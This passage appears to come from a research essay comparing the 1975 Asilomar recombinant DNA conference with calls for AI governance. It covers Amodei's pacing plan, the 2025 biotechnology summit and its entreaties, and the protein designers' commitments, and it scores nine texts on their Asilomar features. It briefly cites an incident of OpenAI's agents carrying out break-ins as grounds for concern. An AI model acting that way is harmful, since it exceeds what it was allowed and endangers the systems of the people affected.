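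Nate Soares of MIRI, the institute that had published Grace's case study, thought the statement's careful wording played down the danger. He wrote that if experts disagreed as much about whether a bridge was safe as they did about AI, the bridge would close immediately.

The signatories also differed on who should take the lead. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, came closest to the 1974 approach because he wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI thought the pace of progress should be decided democratically rather than by individual laboratories. Science for the People had made a similar demand of the biologists. OpenAI itself endorsed the statement and said it hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government".

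### Amodei and the bank supervisors

Amodei had more reason than most company heads to think of molecular biology. He started his career as a biologist, as he recalled in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His first essay on the subject came out in September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out a plan in three steps:

- Each leading AI company lets a team of outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's, to check whether it is keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
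- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Amodei's precedent for the first step was banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's own staff. He did not mention the 1975 Asilomar conference when he laid out the plan. Banking is probably the better model for his purpose, because he wanted companies to be able to verify that their competitors were keeping their word, and the 1974 letter did not provide for inspectors.

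Within days, David Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, pointed out a weakness in the banking comparison too. Karpf (2026) observed in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, while evaluators invited in by a company have no such power behind them. He did not think the AI industry could be relied on to restrain itself, and noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The biologists had overcome a similar difficulty when the NIH adopted their rules. Amodei had already called on governments to require the same access at other companies, and in November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which includes proposed principles for AI legislation. A legal requirement would meet Karpf's objection only if it carried serious penalties.

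Competition law is another reason why AI companies cannot simply do what Berg's committee did, since a court may treat an agreement between rivals to hold back products as a cartel. Geoff Penington of OpenAI raised antitrust problems in a comment he made when signing the July statement, which Mowshowitz reproduced. Amodei likewise wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The eleven scientists who signed the 1974 letter faced much less antitrust risk because they were asking colleagues, mostly in universities and public institutes, to postpone experiments.

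Amodei's view of timing is also hard to reconcile with the biologists' example. He wrote that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. Researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of that period, he argued, and trying would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought the models were worth studying, and he could cite a real incident, the break-ins by OpenAI's agents. Berg's committee had acted at an earlier stage, on a risk that it admitted nobody had demonstrated.

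The biologists could have answered Amodei's question, though. They needed some months to hold a meeting and agree on precautions. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two of research before AI reached critical levels of capability, but he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

In October the radio reporter Fountain (2026) connected the calls for a slowdown with the biologists, asking in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* whether AI leaders could follow their example. Fountain described the slowdown as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to go first.

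### Lawmakers, and how little the record covers

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the July 2023 hearing, had social media as his precedent. Russell quoted him as saying at a hearing that May that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media". Blumenthal complained that legislators had done too little, whereas the biologists had feared what legislators might do. He probably finds the standard Asilomar story of little use, because in it scientists settle everything without help from Congress.

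Opinion did not divide neatly between academics, company staff and lawmakers. Russell and Blumenthal both wanted Congress to act, as did Amodei by November 2026, and the employees also asked for government help. Suleyman, who headed a company as Amodei did, looked back to a meeting that scientists had run for themselves.

This evidence comes from one book, one witness's testimony, a remark by one senator, two essays by the same man, and a short statement with comments. Andrew Trask calculated that the statement's signatories from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made up about 4% of those companies' AI staff, though Mowshowitz noted that the share was much higher among the best-known researchers. Someone who leaves Asilomar out of one text may mention it in another. Russell's omission of Asilomar is better evidence than the employees' omission, because he discussed about a dozen precedents and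 the employees didn't discuss any.

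## The 2025 Spirit of Asilomar meeting and other gatherings on AI and biology

Heads and employees of AI companies rarely mentioned the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975, but scientists who use AI in biology have mentioned them several times, and some have met at the same conference centre. The largest of these gatherings was The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology, an anniversary summit held there from 23 to 26 February 2025. About 300 people came to discuss new hazards in biology, including AI tools that design DNA and proteins. They left without a joint statement, but over the next few months they produced 27 separate documents, which they called entreaties.

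### Who met in 2025, and what they discussed

Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University in Houston, led the planning with Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, and colleagues at the Science History Institute in Philadelphia. Cernea Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, reports that Campos opened the summit by describing how differently people remember 1975. Some see it as a model of ethical self-government, some as a needless disruption of research, and others as an elite's attempt to escape regulation. Without saying who was right, Campos proposed "a different kind of spirit of Asilomar", in which people come together face to face. Suleyman had wanted the letter of Asilomar as well as the spirit, but Campos asked only for the spirit, in a form loose enough that nearly any conference could satisfy it.

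The organisers wanted a much more varied guest list than Berg's. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, counts 300 people from six continents, including Africans and Chinese, who he says were completely absent in 1975. About a fifth were young researchers, whom the organisers called next-generation leaders. Social scientists, regulators, entrepreneurs, campaigners for and against genetically modified crops, and Indigenous people also attended. A dance company performed a piece about CRISPR, and tapes of the 1975 debates played in the former chapel where the biologists had held them. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) lists Stanley Cohen, the reporter Michael Rogers and Janet Mertz at a round table called "Voices from 1975". Mertz, whose shelved experiment had started the worry, seems to have missed the 1975 meeting.

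The agenda was much broader as well. The organisers divided it into five themes:

- research on pathogens, and biological weapons
- AI and biotechnology
- synthetic cells, including "mirror life", which would consist of mirror-image versions of natural molecules and might get past immune systems
- engineered organisms released into fields, water or human bodies
- the future of biotechnology, including who controls it and who benefits

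Baltimore had excluded weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings from the 1975 agenda. The first theme of the 2025 meeting brought weapons back, but Cobb recalls no debate on altering humans, on gain-of-function research or on gene drives, which spread an engineered trait through a wild population. He says the organisers had not wanted these gaps and had specifically drawn attention to gain-of-function research, but participants discussed other subjects.

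The participants also looked further ahead than those in 1975. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had joined other scientists in calling for a moratorium on mirror life. She expected to talk about "safeguarding technologies that barely exist right now", according to Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025). Grace had looked for that kind of foresight in the 1975 meeting and found very little.

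### AI as a tool for biologists

People who ask for an Asilomar for AI usually want AI developers to do for their whole field what the biologists did for recombinant DNA. The AI theme at the summit covered only software that reads and designs DNA and proteins, and the chance that someone might use it to make a dangerous organism or toxin. That danger is still biological, and someone still has to make the organism or toxin in a laboratory or order it from a company. Safeguards like those of 1975 are easier to imagine for this danger than for an AI system that designs its own successors, the risk that most worried the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

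The two subjects are easy to conflate. Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* lists AI first among the summit's topics, and Campos said in Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* that audiences who hear about recombinant DNA "might have AI going through their heads".

Yana Bromberg of Emory University, Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan and Russ Altman of Stanford chaired the AI theme. The organisers had planned four working groups for it, but only two met, according to *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"* (Kosmehl, 2025). Naomi Kosmehl works for Save Our Seeds, which campaigns on genetically modified crops, and attended the meeting as one of its next-generation leaders.

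One group discussed governance and agreed that rules should cover each stage of an AI tool's development, because the risks and the opportunities to control them change from stage to stage. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* lists the stages as access to data, development of the algorithm, synthesis of the molecule, and deployment.

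The other group argued about data. Biologists have good reasons to share genetic sequences freely, but a model can learn from the same sequences how to design a pathogen. Rice University gives the example of Evo 2, a model that was trained on a vast collection of genomes and can write new genetic sequences. Its developers left viruses known to infect people out of the training data. Within a month of the model's publication, a user had put the missing data back and posted the altered model on GitHub, a website for sharing code.

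The developers had tried a safeguard similar to Brenner's crippled bacteria by withholding the knowledge that would have made their model dangerous. But a model is a file, so anyone who downloads it can alter it and pass it on. A biologist in the 1970s could also have ignored the crippled strains, but would have needed a laboratory and, in most cases, money from a funder that required those strains. Rice University concludes that safe design will fail without enforceable shared norms.

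Participants disagreed about how much to worry. Kosmehl met some who thought AI was hype, some who already used it and feared that "bad actors" would abuse their open tools, and a small group who opposed any regulation. Margaret Karembu, the director of ISAAA AfriCenter, a biotechnology organisation, came in from the session next door and was awed by the progress. She found the participants unsure what risks, if any, the new sequences might carry, and anxious to know who would own the next generation of tools.

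Jon Cohen, reporting for *Science*, found no consensus on AI either. In *Spineless. Again*, a commentary on Cohen's report, Wain-Hobson quotes Bromberg describing a split between people who were "super rosy" and people who thought "we're going to blow up the world". Altman, one of the theme's three chairs, doubted that AI would help anyone make a biological weapon, because there were "way easier ways to wreak havoc". The theme's entreaty would nonetheless warn about that danger.

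### Why there was no joint statement

In 1975 the participants had one technique to deal with, and they voted on one text. Cobb thought nothing similar could have happened in 2025, because the attendees had such varied interests and no single issue outweighed the others. Even adopting a position paper for each theme soon proved impossible, so the attendees wrote nearly 30 outline statements instead and kept discussing them online for weeks after the meeting.

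Each statement, or entreaty, needed the support of at least 10% of the attendees, or about 30 people, before the organisers would publish it. Drafting, revising and endorsing them took three months. On 2 June 2025 Campos announced at Rice that 27 entreaties had passed, and the university's Fondren Library keeps them in an open online archive. Making Science Public mentions proposals, frameworks, videos and AI-simulated debates among the entreaties.

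The organisers chose the word "entreaty" so that people could sign without agreeing with every detail. Cobb quotes the definition as "an endorsed and earnest request for consideration", and the archive defines it as "a humble but urgent request for engagement", neither of which commits the signatories to anything.

The 2025 summit let a small minority of attendees publish an entreaty, whereas each of FLI's 2017 principles needed 90% support. An entreaty can therefore be much more specific than an FLI principle, but it is not necessarily the view of the summit, since up to nine-tenths of the attendees may have declined to endorse it.

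Opinions differ on whether the lack of a joint statement was a failure. Karembu wrote that nobody had expected predetermined or guaranteed outcomes, and that spring Cernea Clark had already described the entreaties as the intended result. But Kong (2025), in *On Trust*, itself one of the entreaties, recalls a "presumptive goal" of writing collective statements in the theme groups, perhaps calling for a ban on bioweapons research or agreeing to forgo mirror life. The organisers probably never planned a single text for everybody, but some participants had hoped for more agreement within each theme than they got.

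Making Science Public draws on the philosophy of language to argue that a deeper change has occurred. People who make a promise bind themselves, while people who make a request try to get someone else to act. The biologists of 1975 promised not to proceed without containment, and the NIH turned their promise into official rules. People who sign an entreaty promise nothing, so on this argument a regulator has nothing to ratify.

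The distinction is useful because the 2025 attendees were mostly making requests, while the 1975 participants were mostly agreeing to limit their own work. The conclusion about regulators is less convincing. The NIH took over a scheme that matched experiments to precautions, but an agency could just as easily adopt a good scheme that scientists had only requested. The NIH's readiness to act mattered more. The historian Susan Wright, whom Wain-Hobson quotes, argues that the organisers designed the 1975 conference to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls. No agency was similarly ready to act on the 2025 entreaties.

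The nearest equivalent was the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. On 27 February 2025, the day after the summit, it held a workshop at Stanford with the Hoover Institution, where Endy is a senior fellow. Fifty scholars, officials and industry leaders discussed much the same five themes, and the OECD planned to use the discussions in its recommendations to member states. The NIH committee also met the day after the 1975 conference, but it set conditions for the laboratories it funded, while the OECD can only advise governments.

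In August 2026 Yonatan Chemla and Christopher Voigt published a review of all 27 entreaties in *Trends in Biotechnology*. They grouped the entreaties under regulation, governance, release, data, research and community, and tried to reconcile positions that did not obviously agree. The organising committee had done similar work overnight in 1975, but this review came 18 months after the summit and without a vote.

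### What the AI entreaty asks for

Cobb considered the entreaty on AI the most detailed of the 27. Bromberg, Imperiale and Altman led its drafting. In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, they and their colleagues predict that AI will greatly speed up useful discoveries in biology, and that this will be one of its deepest contributions to society. They also warn that AI can make accidents more likely and help people who want to develop biological weapons.

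They cite three safeguards from recent research: limits on who may use the most capable tools, audits of AI systems, and mandatory screening of orders for DNA and other biological molecules. But they concede that many such safeguards do not exist yet or still need proper evaluation. Berg and his colleagues were just as frank about their estimates of risk in 1975, but their precautions were further along, because air locks and safety cabinets already existed, even if the crippled bacteria did not.

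The entreaty's proposals, which its drafters call "considerations for action", include the following:

- Developers would build safeguards into new applications, so that investigators could trace a harmful design to its source.
- Companies that make DNA to order would adopt "AI-resilient" screening. If screeners look only for known threats, they may miss a harmful sequence that an AI tool has newly invented.
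- Orders for biological molecules would go into a confidential log, under a protocol of "selective revelation".
- A system of "data access levels" would grade AI models by risk, on the pattern of the biosafety levels that grew out of the 1975 meeting.

The last proposal borrows more directly from 1975 than any other in these discussions of AI. It takes up the sixth of the nine features, matching graded risks to containment. Kosmehl heard a version that graded the data instead of the models, from open access to strict licensing. The drafters did not think the levels would be enough alone, and wanted to add watermarks, encryption, checks on users' credentials, and a way to flag users who cause concern. The Evo 2 case shows why, since an access level cannot restrict a model that people have already downloaded or data that they can get elsewhere.

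The drafters want national and international regulations, incentives to follow them, and compatible rules across the main countries. These are mostly tasks for governments. In 1974, Berg's committee asked its colleagues to stop work until safeguards were ready, but none of these measures would require that of biologists or AI developers.

### Complaints about the summit, and the replies

The summit drew opposition before any entreaties had been written. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), published on the summit's second day, describes an open statement signed by 49 organisations and 41 individuals. The signatories rejected the summit as "a closed-door event of screened participants geared towards those who stand to gain", and wanted governments to regulate biotechnology. According to GMWatch, several scientists critical of biotechnology had applied to attend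 but were not admitted. Science for the People had made much the same complaint in 1975.

On the first afternoon, before the experts convened, the public could attend three hours of conversations and art about the 1975 meeting, according to the event listing *Spirit of Asilomar*. The organisers had also let in some of their critics, including Kosmehl. But the public session was about history, and the people who attended it had no say in the entreaties.

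Kosmehl had hoped to hear how scientists would take responsibility for the risks of their own work. She heard much more about the public's lack of trust in biotechnology, and some working groups ended up discussing how to lobby ministers with success stories. One scientist told her, "I don't want to be governed, I want to move fast". When someone suggested refusing money from DARPA, the US military's research agency, people laughed politely, and one replied that there would then be no projects left. She thought the participants saw danger in bad actors and in mirror life, but hardly ever in their own work.

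Other witnesses support parts of this account. Kong, who liked the summit, also left thinking that the field needed trust most, though he meant this hopefully. Cobb watched a researcher offer to drink his synthetic microbe to prove that it was safe, as another had claimed to have done in 1975. Paul Friedrichs, a former White House pandemic official, urged people working on the statements "to highlight the promise of these technologies", because the Trump administration was cutting research funding. Kosmehl's claim that attendees from the Global South had no part in organising or structuring the working groups looks too strong, since Karembu chaired the sub-theme on communication and community.

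Annick Bossu's *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream* (2025) criticised the results more than the atmosphere. Bossu, writing for Inf'OGM, a French publication that monitors genetically modified organisms, asked whether the lack of a joint statement was an admission of failure. She called the failure to suggest a moratorium like the one of the 1970s an ideological step backwards, and she described the recommendations on AI as non-binding. She took her account of the mood at the summit from Kosmehl, so the two articles are not independent evidence of it.

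Bossu is right that the AI recommendations are not binding, but she overstates the lack of interest in restraint. Adamala had already called for a moratorium on mirror life, and Cohen reported broad agreement on red lines for both mirror life and bioweapons. Bossu herself quotes an entreaty in favour of "'red lines' that science practitioners will not cross", though she distrusts its conditional wording. Of the entreaties, this one seems to come closest to a promise by scientists about their own work.

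Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the group Biosafety Now, thought the participants had agreed only on the easy cases of mirror life, whose dangers are perhaps a decade away, and biological weapons, which almost nobody defends. They reached no agreement on research with dangerous pathogens, although virologists had been making new and possibly pandemic viruses since 2011. He blamed intellectual weakness and scientists' dependence on their funders. His evidence came from Cohen's article, but Cobb, who attended the meeting, confirms that gain-of-function research got little attention.

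This criticism is serious for anyone who regards the summit as a second Asilomar. The biologists in 1975 agreed on rules for experiments they already could and wanted to do, while participants in 2025 found it easier to agree about things that hardly anyone was doing. The subjects they could not agree on included AI, which many of them were already using.

Even some friendly participants wanted more from the meeting. Richard Roberts, a Nobel laureate who had attended in 1975, told Cohen he was "a bit disappointed" because he had not seen a really clear agenda. Imperiale doubted that anyone could repeat the earlier meeting. He thought it was right to gather the experts in 1975, when very few people could do the work, but the tools had since become cheap and widespread, and he no longer believed that researchers alone should decide.

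The warmest accounts describe the experience of taking part. Abugu (2025), another of the next-generation leaders, wrote that what emerged was "not consensus, but something deeper", meaning a sense of the human side of science. Vicky Yao, a computer scientist at Rice who helped lead the governance group on AI, rarely joined policy discussions and found this one eye-opening. Her colleague Jonathan Silberg said that some people were frustrated not to have got further, but he considered the summit "the first leg of a relay race". The critics could accept all this and still object that the participants had not agreed to do anything differently. Cobb, who sympathised with both sides, called the entreaties beginnings rather than conclusions, but also wrote that once large financial interests become involved in a technology, as they had in AI, it is too late to do much to restrict it.

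### The protein designers' commitments of 2024

A smaller group had by then tried something closer to the 1975 approach. On 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit, the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a meeting in Seattle on the responsible use of AI. Researchers now use AI to design new proteins for medicines and vaccines. The institute's *Results from our summit on responsible AI* describes a gathering of academics, funders, security experts and officials, including people from the White House science office. The attendees planned a set of voluntary guidelines.

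The organisers did have Asilomar in mind. Ian Haydon, the institute's head of communications and a member of the panel that prepared the resulting text, said of the 1975 conference, "That was our explicit model for the summit we hosted in October", according to GeekWire (2024). Few people in these debates have been so direct, but the comparison seems to have been background for the group rather than part of its public case. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, an announcement adapted from Haydon's writing, does not mention 1975.

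More than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries had signed the text when it came out in March 2024, and the number later passed 170. The signatories included the institute's director, David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize later that year, and George Church, whom Grace had interviewed for her case study. Eric Horvitz also signed. In 2009 he had played down the parallel with the 1975 meeting, but the risks here were much closer to those the biologists had faced.

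The signatories promised to avoid research "likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse of our technologies". They also promised to develop tests for dangerous abilities in their AI models and run them before releasing the models, to report research they found concerning, and to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders for hazards. The promise about DNA is about as concrete as a rule from the 1975 Asilomar conference, since a colleague could check a laboratory's invoices. The signatories also favoured openness, and would limit access to an AI system only when they had identified a meaningful risk from it and had not resolved it.

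Unlike most of the entreaties, these are promises about the signatories' own work. They are morally binding only on the individuals who signed, not on their universities or companies, and the organisers told GeekWire that they did not intend to enforce the text. No moratorium preceded it. Researchers at Google DeepMind, which had built the best-known AI system for predicting protein structures, were not among the early signatories, though a spokesperson pointed to the company's own principles and to the outside experts it had consulted.

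Haydon called implementation "the next and most important step" and expected scientists to work on it with funders, publishers and policymakers. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), an article by biosecurity specialists, two of whom had signed as supporters, praised the commitments as a crucial first step but called such voluntary agreements insufficient. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* describes a follow-up meeting in January 2025, ten months after the protein designers published their commitments, where participants were still recommending actions for scientists, policymakers and funders. In 1975, by contrast, the NIH had adopted the biologists' rules in a day.

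Haydon also warned that what works for large language models would not necessarily work in chemistry or molecular biology, because each area of AI has its own risks. Likewise, what works for protein design may not work for general-purpose models. Protein designers share a discipline and a supply chain, and they can protect the public partly by being careful about where they buy DNA. Companies that train general-purpose models have no supplier who could check each dangerous use in the same way.

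### The "Asilomar Principles" of April 2026

The most recent of these meetings was entirely about weapons, the subject that Baltimore had excluded in 1975. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which researches the spread of weapons, brought more than 100 experts to Asilomar on 8 and 9 April 2026 to discuss how AI might affect nuclear and biological weapons. They came from universities, think tanks, national laboratories, governments and AI companies.

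On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was restricting access to its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) also cites a 2026 safety report which found that several AI companies had added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. At the anniversary summit a year earlier, Altman had doubted that AI would be much use for developing such weapons.

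Herzog and colleagues called the setting fitting because Asilomar "has long been associated with landmark efforts to govern transformative technologies". That could refer to the biologists' meeting, FLI's 2017 conference, or both. They did not claim to be copying either. They wanted a standing forum, which neither had provided, where AI developers and security experts would decide together which new capabilities needed limits. They reasoned that the companies would notice a new capability first, but would need weapons experts to tell them whether it was dangerous. They described the April meeting as the start of an "Asilomar Process".

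*The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026), which followed in June, contains seven principles. The conference's secretariat adopted them "on the basis of deliberations" among the experts. The participants did not adopt the principles themselves, and the text does not record how many of them agreed with any of it. By contrast, the biologists of 1975 had voted, FLI had surveyed its guests on every wording, and even an entreaty needed 30 names. Readers who see "Asilomar Principles" and "more than 100 experts" together could easily assume that the experts had signed.

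The principles are also not binding. The secretariat offered them as a guide and an agenda for further research, open to refinement. Several are as general as FLI's, for instance that AI "must protect human survival" and that its governance must be globally inclusive. Others go further, requiring that AI systems never initiate or authorise the use of nuclear weapons and that people be able to override them even when time is short. Under the principles, governments should bring new surveillance and nuclear command systems into service only after someone has shown that they make nuclear use less likely. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to use the system, as Russell had wanted in his Senate testimony.

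Under the fourth principle, AI companies should assess new capabilities before release, consider whether these make it easier to acquire or use weapons, and support stronger oversight as the risks grow. The secretariat added that the companies' legal and financial obligations should reflect the priority of preventing extinction. Neither statement specifies which models a company should hold back. Berke and colleagues left that question to the later stages of the process. Herzog and colleagues observed that the industry had often stopped short of restricting its own commercially valuable models.

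## What speakers meant, and which features of 1975 they cited or left out

People who call for an "Asilomar" for AI can disagree about what should happen next, because the term can mean a conference, a pause in work, or a set of agreed rules. A company could send its chief scientist to a conference without pausing any work, or pause its work without agreeing to any rules.

### Six meanings of the name

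Some speakers mean a meeting of insiders. In *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy*, Chehadé (2024) argued that governments move too slowly to write good rules for AI and that companies are too busy competing. He wanted scientists to write the rules, as he believed they had for nuclear weapons, DNA and the internet. Companies would adopt them voluntarily, and governments would step in only if necessary. He proposed a conference of at most two dozen independent scientists. His main model was the 1957 meeting at Pugwash, Nova Scotia, where 22 scientists discussed the danger of nuclear weapons, and he cited Asilomar as another example of the same method.

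Rogers, who had reported from the 1975 conference, used the comparison mainly to refer to a halt to work. He paired the 1974 letter with the 2023 pause letter because the signatories of both asked researchers to stop some of their work. That parallel would hold even if the Asilomar conference had never taken place.

In the Quartz article, the main thing to copy from Asilomar was a set of rules, agreed across the industry, on which research was hazardous and how to limit it.

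A turning point is a vaguer idea. Yampolskiy predicted that people would one day consider the 2017 conference as important as the 1975 one, without having to say what either had decided. The turn also need not be towards caution. A reviewer for the Center for Genetics and Society wrote that the 1975 meeting "essentially jump-started the biotech industry".

Sometimes "Asilomar" is only part of a document's name, and people can use it without knowing about the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA. The Future of Life Institute says on its home page that it is best known for the Asilomar AI principles. ACR 96, a California resolution of 2023, lists the 23 principles, according to the text on LegiScan, a legislation-tracking site.

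In its most recent use, "Asilomar moment" means proof that competitors can hold back. In October 2026 the radio reporter Fountain asked whether AI leaders could follow the example of scientists who had slowed down for safety. This meaning relies on the fact that rival researchers stopped when nobody could force them to, and hardly at all on the conference or its rules.

Writers also shift from one meaning to another. The Harvard International Review essay moves from the place name to the biologists when it says that the 2017 principles "reiterate the concerns expressed by the participants of the 1975 convention". But the biologists worried about dangerous bacteria, and the principles deal with such things as personal data and autonomous weapons. The two groups shared little more than the venue and a general wish to be careful.

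### A letter to Newsday, sentence by sentence

Michael Hadjiargyrou, a reader from Centerport on Long Island, called for an AI Asilomar in *Musings* (2026), on Newsday's letters page of 5 October. His letter has only nine sentences, which makes it a convenient example of how to compare an invocation of Asilomar with the nine features of the 1975 meeting. A feature counts as cited if he mentions any true part of it, even briefly. It counts as misstated if he gets it wrong in a way that would mislead a reader about it, and as left out if he does neither.

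He began by saying that leaders should not dismiss news of AI's threat to human existence, a point unrelated to 1975. He then asked AI companies and scientists to organise a meeting like the one molecular biologists had convened. Here he cited the fourth feature, a mostly scientific gathering, though he did not mention the invitations or the journalists. He did not cite the second feature, who called the moratorium. He also gave companies a larger role than they had in 1975, when Merck, General Electric and Searle sent scientists, according to Cobb, but did not organise anything.

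Hadjiargyrou wrote in his third sentence that the talks had centred on biohazards and regulation, and had aimed at voluntary safety rules. The mention of biohazards counts as citing the limited agenda. The word "voluntary" is harder to classify because the vote at Asilomar bound nobody, but the NIH then required the laboratories it funded to follow the rules. He was describing what the participants were aiming for, so the seventh feature, adoption by a funder, counts as left out rather than misstated.

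He added that the worries of 1975 were mostly about potential risks. That is true, and Berg's committee had said so, but it is not one of the nine features, so it gets no mark.

In his fifth sentence, he said that the conference produced safety principles and that many of them are still in place. He did not mention containment or its four levels, so the sixth feature counts as left out. Parts of the agreement lasted in the NIH guidelines, but Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argued that the meeting's legacy lies in its approach to scientific self-regulation rather than in its specific rules.

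Hadjiargyrou started by asking for a meeting similar to Asilomar, but in the sixth sentence he concluded that AI companies and scientists should model their own rules on the principles established there. AI researchers could easily hold such a meeting and write rules that had nothing in common with the biologists' rules, many of which were about gloves, air locks and pipettes. They could more plausibly borrow the idea that precautions should match the estimated risk, but he did not mention it.

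In the last three sentences he warned that "just because we can do something does not mean we should", and called for guidelines as companies race towards AI that improves itself. He didn't mention the moratorium, though it would have been an excellent example of people not doing something they could do. He also left out the fear of legislation, the public disputes and the patent.

The letter therefore cites two features, leaves out seven and misstates none. Newsday limits letters to 200 words, which largely excuses the omissions.

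### Nine texts and nine features

The table applies the same test to nine texts. In seven, "Asilomar" refers to the biologists' 1975 conference: the letter, the articles by Chehadé, Rogers, *Quartz* and the *Harvard International Review*, Crowcroft's 2026 slide, and the critique by Blue and Hogan. The critique is marked only on its history of that conference. In the other two, the Future of Life Institute's pause letter and ACR 96, "Asilomar" refers to the 2017 principles. C means cited, M means misstated, and L means left out.

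| Feature of 1975 | Quartz | Rogers | Blue and Hogan | Harvard International Review | Newsday | Chehadé | Crowcroft | Pause letter | ACR 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Moratorium on certain experiments | C | C | M | M | L | L | L | L | L |
| 2. Researchers themselves called it | C | C | C | C | L | L | L | L | L |
| 3. Agenda limited to safety | L | L | C | L | C | M | L | L | L |
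| 4. Invited, mostly scientists, with journalists | C | C | C | C | C | C | L | L | L |
| 5. Lawyers, and fear of legislation | C | C | C | C | L | L | L | L | L |
| 6. Graded risks matched to containment | C | L | C | C | L | L | L | L | L |
| 7. A funder adopted the rules | C | C | C | C | L | L | L | L | L |
| 8. Public disputes and bills, then looser rules | L | C | L | M | L | L | L | L | L |
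| 9. Patent application before the meeting | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | L |

The seven texts about the biologists received 26 marks for features cited, 4 for features misstated and 33 for features left out, a total of 63. Six of the seven writers mentioned that the meeting was mostly for scientists, and none mentioned that Stanford had already applied for a patent. Only Rogers gave a correct account of any of the public disputes. The pause letter and ACR 96 add 18 omissions, but these are not evidence of how well anyone remembers 1975.

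A few marks are debatable. Blue and Hogan mention a later patent but are marked as leaving out the ninth feature, because that feature is about the application coming before the meeting. The *Quartz* article gets credit for the NIH's role even though it wrongly dates the agency's advisory committee to 1976. The committee had met the day after the conference. Chehadé's misstatement is only one word, "ethical". He wrote that the scientists had drawn up guidelines for "safe and ethical" research, but the organisers had deliberately kept the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda.

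The nine texts are all in English and were chosen mainly for their prominence, with a slide and a reader's letter added for contrast. The counts cannot show how common the phrase is or what most people mean by it.

### How the omissions change the lesson

The patent application was already known when these people were writing. *AI out of control* (2009), a blog post about the AAAI's panel on the future of AI, mentions that Cohen and Boyer "had just applied for a patent" when the conference met. Leaving out the application makes the biologists look more disinterested than they were and sharpens the contrast the *Quartz* and *Harvard International Review* articles draw between them and today's company researchers.

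The omission weakens Chehadé's argument most. He thought it most important that the participants in his conference be free of "profit-centric motives", and he offered the 1975 meeting as proof that his approach works. But two signatories of the call for a moratorium stood to be named as inventors on a patent. If the meeting succeeded anyway, his condition may be stricter than necessary, since people with a financial interest can sometimes write decent rules. If their interests tainted the result, he needs another precedent.

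Leaving out the public disputes, or getting their timing wrong, makes the meeting look more conclusive than it was. Rogers gave no dates for the protests in Cambridge and San Francisco and described them before he described the meeting. A reader could easily think that the protests prompted the meeting and that the scientists' rules ended the protests. The *Harvard International Review* essay goes further. It lists objections by George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, among the worries that led to the 1974 moratorium, though Wald is known mainly for opposing Harvard's planned laboratory in 1976. It also places the threat from Congress too early.

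Speakers also leave out an encouraging side of the disputes. According to a Science History Institute podcast, Cambridge was the epicentre of the controversy in 1976 and now has more than 250 biotechnology companies. Harvard and MIT probably contributed much more to that growth than the city's review board did. Still, the board did not drive the industry away, which supports Blizovsky's view that public oversight and innovation can go together.

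The organisers attributed their agreement to the limited agenda. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* quotes Berg as saying in 2008 that a conference seeking consensus on more contentious questions would be "doomed to acrimony and policy stagnation". It also reports that public interest groups took no part in 1975. Someone who recommends an Asilomar for AI without mentioning any of this may expect the same agreement from a meeting on jobs, weapons, surveillance and human extinction.

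Four of the seven writers left out the graded containment, so their readers might suppose that the biologists had only issued a statement of good intentions. Graded containment is also one of the hardest features to apply to AI, because it assumes that the dangerous thing will stay in the laboratory. Even some biologists no longer assume that. Greenfieldboyce (2025) interviewed John Marken of the California Institute of Technology about engineered bacteria that could live in concrete and repair its cracks. Marken called the idea "very counter to the conventional notions of biocontainment" of 50 years ago. Chatbots, like Marken's bacteria and unlike Berg's, are meant to be used outside the laboratory.

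Four writers mentioned the moratorium, but two of them described it as a halt to recombinant DNA research in general, when it covered only some experiments. The exaggeration makes the biologists' sacrifice look larger, but it also makes the moratorium a worse precedent for the pause letter, in which FLI asked laboratories to stop training only the most powerful systems.

### When one feature is enough

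Speakers can mention Asilomar without listing all nine facts. An omission matters if including the missing fact would change the lesson they draw.

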